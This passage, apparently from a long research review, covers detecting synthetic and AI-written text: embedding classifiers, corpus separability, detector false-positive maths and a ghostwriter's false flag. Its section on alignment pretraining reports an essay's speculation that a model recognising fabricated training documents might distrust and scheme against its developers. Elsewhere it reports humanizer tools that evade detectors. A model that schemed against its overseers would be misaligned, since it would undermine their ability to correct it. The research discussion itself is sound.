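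The comparison doesn't show which part of the pipeline caused the difference. The pipeline's prompts included detailed facts and real example notes, and the examples alone might have brought the style much closer to that of real notes. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that their direct prompts were sparse and that better ones might have improved the results.

### Separable notes can still be useful

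The synthetic notes were meant for training and testing other systems, so Lin and colleagues tried them on a practical task. They trained a logistic regression to predict a client's most urgent need from 18 categories and tested it on 6,254 real notes from clients whose notes were not in its training data.

| Training notes | Number | F1, averaged over categories | Share of the real-note score |
|---|---|---|---|
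| Real | 30,216 | 0.528 | 100% |
| Synthetic, pipeline | 1,895 | 0.438 | 83% |
| Synthetic, direct prompts | 162 | 0.267 | 51% |
| None (always guess the commonest need) | – | 0.026 | 5% |

A classifier of clients' needs trained on synthetic notes still learned most of what it could have learned from real notes, even though another classifier could easily tell the two kinds of notes apart. This can happen because the two tasks can use different directions in embedding space. If all the synthetic notes are shifted in a direction unrelated to the client's needs, the shift makes them easy to detect but does not affect the classification of needs.

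Much of the gap between 83% and 51% comes from the number of notes. When the researchers trained on 162 notes of each kind, the pipeline's notes reached 56% of the real-note score and the direct notes reached 51%. The pipeline's notes scored higher in all ten repetitions, but a sevenfold difference in squared MMD corresponded to a gap of only five percentage points.

The 83% could be slightly too high, because the language model that extracted the facts behind the synthetic notes also labelled the needs in the real ones. One of the researchers checked this by labelling 250 real notes by hand, and the figure measured against those labels was 84%.

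Image research gives another reason not to treat distance as a measure of usefulness. In *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction*, Desai and Narendra (2026) compared real and synthetic images using the Fréchet distance, which measures how much two sets of embeddings differ in their average and spread. If a smaller distance meant more useful data, the correlation between the distance and the performance of classifiers trained on the synthetic images would be close to −1. Across five datasets, the correlation was −0.96 with one encoder, 0.11 with another and 0.52 with a third.

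### Telling ordinary web collections apart

The case notes differ in authorship as well as in production. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, studied C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, which don't have that difference in authorship. Developers use these large collections of web pages to train language models. All three come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and their creators filtered out poor pages and duplicates in similar ways.

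Mansour and Heckel trained a small language model of 160 million parameters to identify which of three collections a text came from. It was right 74.8% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. When it only had to choose between C4 and FineWeb, it was about 88% accurate. Two machine learning researchers studied examples from both and then sorted 100 texts with an average accuracy of 63%.

To find out what distinguished C4 from FineWeb, Mansour and Heckel changed the texts and trained the classifier again. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every text with one of three prompts:

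| Version of the texts | Accuracy, C4 or FineWeb |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, keeping the format | 83.2% |
| Rewritten freely, keeping length and content | 79.5% |
| Rewritten freely, with little formatting | 66.0% |
| Original wording, formatting removed | 72.4% |
| Original, word counts only | 63.5% |

Formatting accounts for much of the difference, but no single feature explains all of it. Texts in FineWeb are also longer on average, at 621 tokens compared with 425. The classifier could still tell the two collections apart after GPT-4o-mini had rewritten both, even though all the texts were then machine-written. The remaining difference came from how each collection's creators had chosen and cleaned their pages.

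These traces can also carry over into machine-generated text. Mansour and Heckel generated text without a particular prompt, using models pretrained on three different web collections. A classifier trained only on the original web pages matched the generated text to the right collection 89% of the time.

The classifier here was a fully fine-tuned model, so frozen embeddings would probably separate the collections less well. Still, if similar filtering of the same archive produces collections that are 88% separable, a high score between a synthetic collection and a real one, such as the 0.966 for the case notes, is not by itself evidence of machine authorship.

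### Synthetic documents that shape a model's beliefs or values

To influence what a language model believes or how it behaves, some AI developers train it on many synthetic documents, such as invented articles, stories and reports in which a claim is true or an AI system acts well. Whether the model can tell these documents from real ones, and whether that matters, depends partly on how the two collections compare as a whole.

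Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. For one model, about 1% of the training data was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. They then gave the models scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers. The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions for which they had generated no documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. After both models received the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely, the rates were 34% and 9%.

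*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical later training can adopt different values depending on which synthetic documents they were trained on first. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues trained a model on 190 million tokens about an invented rulebook for assigning ships to trade routes. The model then followed the rules over profit in 90% of test cases, but this fell to 13% when 2% of the later training examples favoured profit.

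An online essay, *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, argues that the method could fail more dangerously with more capable models. Its author calls the argument speculative. Language models write the synthetic documents, and nothing else in the training data refers to them, so a capable model should be able to recognise them as fabricated. Earlier research found that models can learn to judge how reliable a document is and give less weight to unreliable ones. As its personality formed, the model would have to make sense of its creators' attempt to control its view of the world. Fiction includes stories of children who rebel after discovering that their parents lied to them, and a model that identified with such a child might distrust its developers and scheme against them.

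One reader replied that there is no empirical evidence for this, and that a model with a good starting disposition should be less likely to resent its training than one without. The reader also saw no need to deceive the model, since developers could tell it that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. They cited *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) as evidence that a document's apparent reliability hardly matters.

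Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a false claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The model came to believe most of the claims tested this way, even though it had rated many of the documents as highly synthetic when asked before the training. Labeling each document as synthetic and false weakened the belief only for egregious claims, such as a wrong law of gravity. Training a model on descriptions of the technique did not make it less susceptible.

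The essay's author agreed that developers should tell the model about the documents, but did not think these results settled the matter. Slocum and colleagues also found that beliefs contradicting basic knowledge were fragile, and that the model's internal representations of them differed from those of true facts. A larger model with a more coherent picture of the world might likewise represent synthetic alignment documents differently from true facts. This experiment was also much smaller than the one by Tice and colleagues, with about 20 million tokens compared with about 11 billion.

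Another reader argued that awareness at the end of training would not be enough, because the model would have to recognise the documents while learning from them or remember them in detail later. By then it would have seen many other kinds of synthetic text and would have no particular reason to single these out. The author accepted that a model lacks this awareness early in training, but suggested that the representations it forms then could affect how it later reasons about its training. On this view, documents that make claims about the world differ from synthetic exercises that only teach a skill.

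### What an embedding test could add

A classifier on frozen embeddings could measure how recognisable the synthetic documents are, but the result would depend heavily on which real documents they are compared with. The synthetic documents from Tice and colleagues all concern AI systems in difficult situations, so separating them from general web pages would mostly be a matter of topic. A fairer comparison would use real articles, stories and papers about AI in similar proportions. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents for each scenario, so the classifier should also be tested on scenarios left out of its training data. The test would also need a real-versus-real control, such as a classifier that separates two human-written collections about AI. If that control scored 0.9, a score of 0.92 for the synthetic documents would be unremarkable.

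A score well above the control would show that an encoder can detect a mark in the documents, but not that a model detects the mark during training or learns differently because of it. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, Llama could recognise the documents and still believed most of their claims.

A score near 0.5 would not be fully reassuring either, because a large model may pick up cues that a small encoder discards. One cue in the essay's argument is that nothing else in the training data refers to the documents. This is a relation between documents, so it would not appear in the embedding of any single one.

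Running a linear probe on the model's hidden states at several points during training would address the question more directly. It could test the suggestion that larger models represent synthetic documents about AI differently from real ones. But even if a probe can tell the two apart, the model may not use that information.

Testing whether recognition changes what a model learns requires training several models on documents that differ only in how recognisable they are, then comparing the models' behaviour. Slocum and colleagues did this on a small scale with their warning notes, but they measured belief in particular facts, so their results don't show whether a model would come to distrust its developers.

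## What a detector's score means for a single document

A teacher or editor who screens a text has to decide whether to act on its score. AUROC, the chance that a random machine text outscores a random human one, is a poor guide to that decision because it includes thresholds that nobody would use.

### From AUROC to a usable threshold

Suppose the scores of human and machine texts follow bell curves with the same spread, and the AUROC is 0.94. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then

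$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.94) \approx 2.20,$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. A threshold that flags 1% of human texts lies 2.33 standard deviations above the human average, slightly above the average machine text. The share of machine texts that the detector catches is

$$\Phi(2.20 - 2.33) \approx 0.45.$$

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share falls to 19%. The same calculation gives a rough idea of what some of the published AUROCs would mean in use:

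| Classifier | Test | AUROC | Implied share caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidya and colleagues, support vector machine | Trained on TinyLlama, tested on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.844 | 19% |
| Quaremba and colleagues, layer-averaged probe | Unseen languages | 0.895 | 29% |
| Maier and colleagues, style embedding | GPT-5.5 | 0.931 | 41% |
| Maier and colleagues, style embedding | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.952 | 51% |
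| Quaremba and colleagues, layer-averaged probe | Unseen domains | 0.974 | 66% |

Real scores may not follow bell curves, so researchers have to measure a detector's catch rate at a low false positive rate directly, and few embedding studies do. Rivera Soto and colleagues come close by measuring only the part of the ROC curve below a 1% false positive rate. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva report a catch rate on RAID, but at a 5% false positive rate. Baidya, Quaremba, Maier, Laubrock and Zeng, each with colleagues, use AUROC for their main comparisons. Kuznetsov, Bethany and Vargas, each with colleagues, mostly use accuracy or F1.

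Many of the test sets are also too small to measure a low false positive rate. Each test set in Quaremba and colleagues' study has 250 human texts, so a 1% false positive rate is only two or three flagged texts. If a detector flags none of $n$ human texts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate is about $3/n$. Ruling out a rate above 0.5% therefore takes about 600 human texts with none flagged.

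### What share of the flags is right

Someone looking at a flagged text needs to know what share of the flagged texts a machine wrote. That share depends on the detector's error rates and on how common machine texts are. If they make up a share $\pi$ of all documents, and the detector catches a share $t$ of them and flags a share $f$ of the human texts, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

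Take 10,000 documents, of which 500 are machine text, and a detector that catches 90% of those:

| False positive rate | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 450 | about 48 | 90% |

Under the bell-curve assumption, a detector needs an AUROC of about 0.997 to catch 90% of AI-generated documents at a 0.5% false positive rate. The detector with an AUROC of 0.94 would catch only 35% at that rate, and 79% of its flags would be correct.

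The share of flagged documents that are machine-written also falls when machine texts are rarer. If they make up 1% of the documents instead of 5%, and a detector catches 90% of them at a 0.5% false positive rate, about 65% of its flags are correct. On a test set split evenly between human and machine texts, 99% of its flags are correct.

The false positive rate that matters is the rate for the kind of text being checked. The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors, in the versions available in June 2026, on 495 passages that 99 well-known authors wrote before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 10% of the fiction but only about 1% of the blog posts and scientific papers. With the same mix of documents and a 90% catch rate, an Originality.ai flag would be correct about 32% of the time for fiction and about 83% of the time for blog posts and scientific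 papers.

Repeated screening raises the risk of a false flag. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, a student who submits 40 essays has an 18% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. If the detector instead reacts to a person's habitual style, fewer students get false flags, but those who do get them repeatedly.

### Commercial detectors under a false positive cap

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, first released in August 2025) compares four detectors. The researchers gathered 1,992 human passages written before 2020, ranging from Amazon reviews averaging about 80 words to novel excerpts averaging nearly 1,000. For each one, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a passage on the same topic and of similar length. The researchers scored all the passages with Pangram, OriginalityAI, GPTZero and an open-source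 RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI had fine-tuned on GPT-2's output.

Each detector has its own scale, so a threshold of 0.5 means something different for each. Jabarian and Imas therefore set a cap on the false positive rate and adjusted each detector's threshold to meet it. With a cap of 0.005, or 0.5%, the detectors missed these shares of the machine texts:

| Detector | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
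|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| OriginalityAI | 7.2% | 23.0% | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

They conclude that only Pangram meets the cap while still detecting machine text accurately.

GPTZero's result is not as bad as it looks. It flagged 0.71% of the human passages, about 14, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. The cap allowed about ten, so GPTZero could meet it only by flagging nothing. With a cap of 1%, it missed no more than 3% of any model's texts. The large gap between the two results therefore depends on a handful of human passages.

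A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many machine texts. OriginalityAI's AUROC was at least 0.984 for every genre and model, yet it missed 23% of Opus 4's texts under the cap. One likely reason is that the same score means different things in different genres. The threshold that best separated human from machine texts was 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés, so no single threshold suits both.

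Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds on the same passages they used to count the misses, which favours every detector. All the machine texts came from one prompt template, and some are unusually easy to spot, such as a published example in which Claude Sonnet 4 refuses to write a joke.

Larger samples of human text support the finding that some detectors have very low false positive rates. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period, in which the researchers treat any flag as an error. An open detector flagged 1,593 pages from the control crawls, and Pangram 4 found no AI writing on any of them.

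*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026), the company's own account, gives an AUROC of 0.9916, a false positive rate of 0.0041% and a false negative rate (the share of machine texts missed) of 0.34%. These three figures cannot all describe the same scores on the same texts. Every machine text above the threshold outscores every human text below it, so the two error rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.9966. The AUROC may come from a harder set of texts.

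Detectors have had mixed results on machine text disguised by a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites text to evade detection. When Jabarian and Imas ran the machine passages through the humanizer StealthGPT, Pangram still missed at most 5% in any genre. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used another humanizer, Undetectable AI, on abstracts that Gemini 3 Flash had written or rewritten, and at least 96% of them then got past both Pangram and GPTZero. The researchers did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning.

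These results apply only indirectly to embedding classifiers. Pangram (2026) describes its version 3.1 as a transformer adapted for sequence classification, which makes it more like a fully fine-tuned encoder than a linear probe on frozen embeddings. Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on how predictable the words are. Of the four detectors in Jabarian and Imas's study, the RoBERTa classifier is closest to those in the embedding literature, and its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78. It was trained on output from GPT-2, a much older generator, so its weak results fit the transfer failures described earlier. The study is evidence that a trained network can combine a low false positive rate with a high catch rate, but it did not test whether a classifier on frozen embeddings can.

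### Asking a language model who wrote the text

A newer method uses a language model instead of a classifier. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading language models a single document and a fixed prompt asking who wrote it, without tools, web access or sample texts. They used 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the entirely machine-written texts and flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by humans. Pangram 4.1 also caught 97% and flagged none of the human texts. One of the researchers works at Pangram's developer.

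At a false positive rate of 1%, recall, the share of machine texts caught, was 96% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. This version of the test also counts as machine text any human draft that a model rewrote or polished.

The models could have been trained on these public datasets, so the team also tested them on 200 stories published or generated after the models' training cutoffs. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. The team also checked whether the models relied on dates, since a mention of 2019 could lead a model to label a text human. Replacing every year with 2026 in 190 dated documents changed at most four judgments by each of the three leading models tested.

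Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right developer for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 20% of texts by models from eight other labs. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 35% of the texts from those eight labs. It also identified who wrote 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, whose authorship had never been public. Its success depended on its familiarity with the writer. On Reddit comments, it named 2% of the users with no recent activity in the forum and 69% of those with more than 500 posts there in the past year.

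Prompting a frontier model serves the same goal as using a style embedding. The style embedding needs reference texts by a candidate author, while the frontier model relies on what it learned about the author in training. A prompted model also has no training set for the detection task, so it can't learn that set's prompts as a shortcut. But Desai and colleagues compared the frontier models only with Pangram and two other trained detectors, ProseLens and IdeaLens, so their results don't show how a linear probe on a frontier model's hidden states would perform.

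### Text without a clean label

All these error rates are based on labeling each text as either human or machine. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, write that researchers don't agree on what they are detecting. One definition they quote includes any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended", which covers a person's essay that a model has translated or corrected for grammar. In their view, detectors usually target only text produced by the most common and direct prompts, and people should treat the scores as references, not as decisive evidence.

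Desai and colleagues ask separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. They count any human text that a model has edited as AI prose, although the lightest edits in one of their datasets change a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, so the researchers did not score it on these texts, where it could be marked wrong just for using a different definition.

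Whether a detector's flag is a fair accusation depends on whether the rules allow AI editing. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of published abstracts without giving it the articles. At a threshold of 0.5, neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013–15, but Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. Pangram therefore caught 64% of the violations if the rule forbids any AI rewriting, but those same flags are false accusations if it allows language help. The prompt asked the model to rewrite the text and make it sound more human, so these edits go further than correcting grammar.

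Pangram had an AUROC of 0.98 in that comparison. It ranked nearly every improved abstract above nearly every original, but more than a third of the improved ones still scored below the threshold.

A linear classifier seems to detect AI-edited text less accurately than fully AI-generated text. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), logistic regression separated human from AI-generated text with an AUROC of 0.97, but its AUROC was only 0.80 for human versus AI-edited text. By the bell-curve calculation, an AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to catching about 13% of edited texts at a 1% false positive rate. EditLens, a model trained to detect editing, reached an AUROC of up to 0.97 for human versus AI-edited text.

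Several researchers therefore treat AI involvement as a matter of degree. Quaremba and colleagues interpret their probe's score as a "continuous spectrum" of how machine-like a text is, because the score tracks how far editing has moved the text from its original. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word, summarises a text by the scope and intensity of its editing, and multiplies the two to get an overall magnitude. A text edited over half its length at an intensity of 0.4 and one edited throughout at 0.2 both have a magnitude of 0.2, although a teacher might judge them very differently.

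A single score also may not show where the machine text is. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes a published article that openly includes passages by ChatGPT. Pangram rated the whole document 93% human and placed some of the ChatGPT passages in segments it confidently classed as human. In other trials, identical sentences changed category when the text around them changed. Pangram labels windows of text, so a sentence's neighbours can affect its label.

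Labels between "human" and "AI" also create a choice of threshold. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both rarely labelled these essays "AI", but GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted its "mixed" label as a detection and accepted its less confident verdicts.

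### The cost of a false flag

NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (October 2026) describes the case of Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience. A prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample, which she says she wrote entirely herself. The client hired someone else, citing experience and fit, but McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flags.

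Flags from several detectors are stronger evidence than a flag from one only if the detectors make different mistakes. If they all react to the same polished style, the second and third flags add little. The story doesn't identify the detectors, so readers can't judge how much weight their agreement deserved.

Word-probability detectors are particularly prone to false flags on text from a language model's training data. Such text is unusually predictable to the model, so a published book can look machine-written, Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR. In late 2022, a detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine wrote a passage from the science blogger Janelle Shane's 2019 book. An unpublished sample like McGraw's would not have this problem, but its style could still trigger a flag. Embedding classifiers can also flag human writing for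 its style if they associate formal words with machines, as Vishnyakov and Gaintseva's steering directions do.

The Authors Guild, which represents writers, says detectors have created an atmosphere "reminiscent of witch hunts". Editors have a problem too. Neil Clarke, who publishes the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, temporarily closed submissions in February 2023 after they had doubled to more than 2,000 a month. He doesn't use detectors, but he thinks some could help editors who check the findings. He says the result should be "rejection, not an accusation."

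McGraw now avoids em dashes and certain words and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping the inconsistency will help prove that a person wrote the text. Callison-Burch says detectors weigh patterns across a whole piece, so removing a few em dashes may not protect her.
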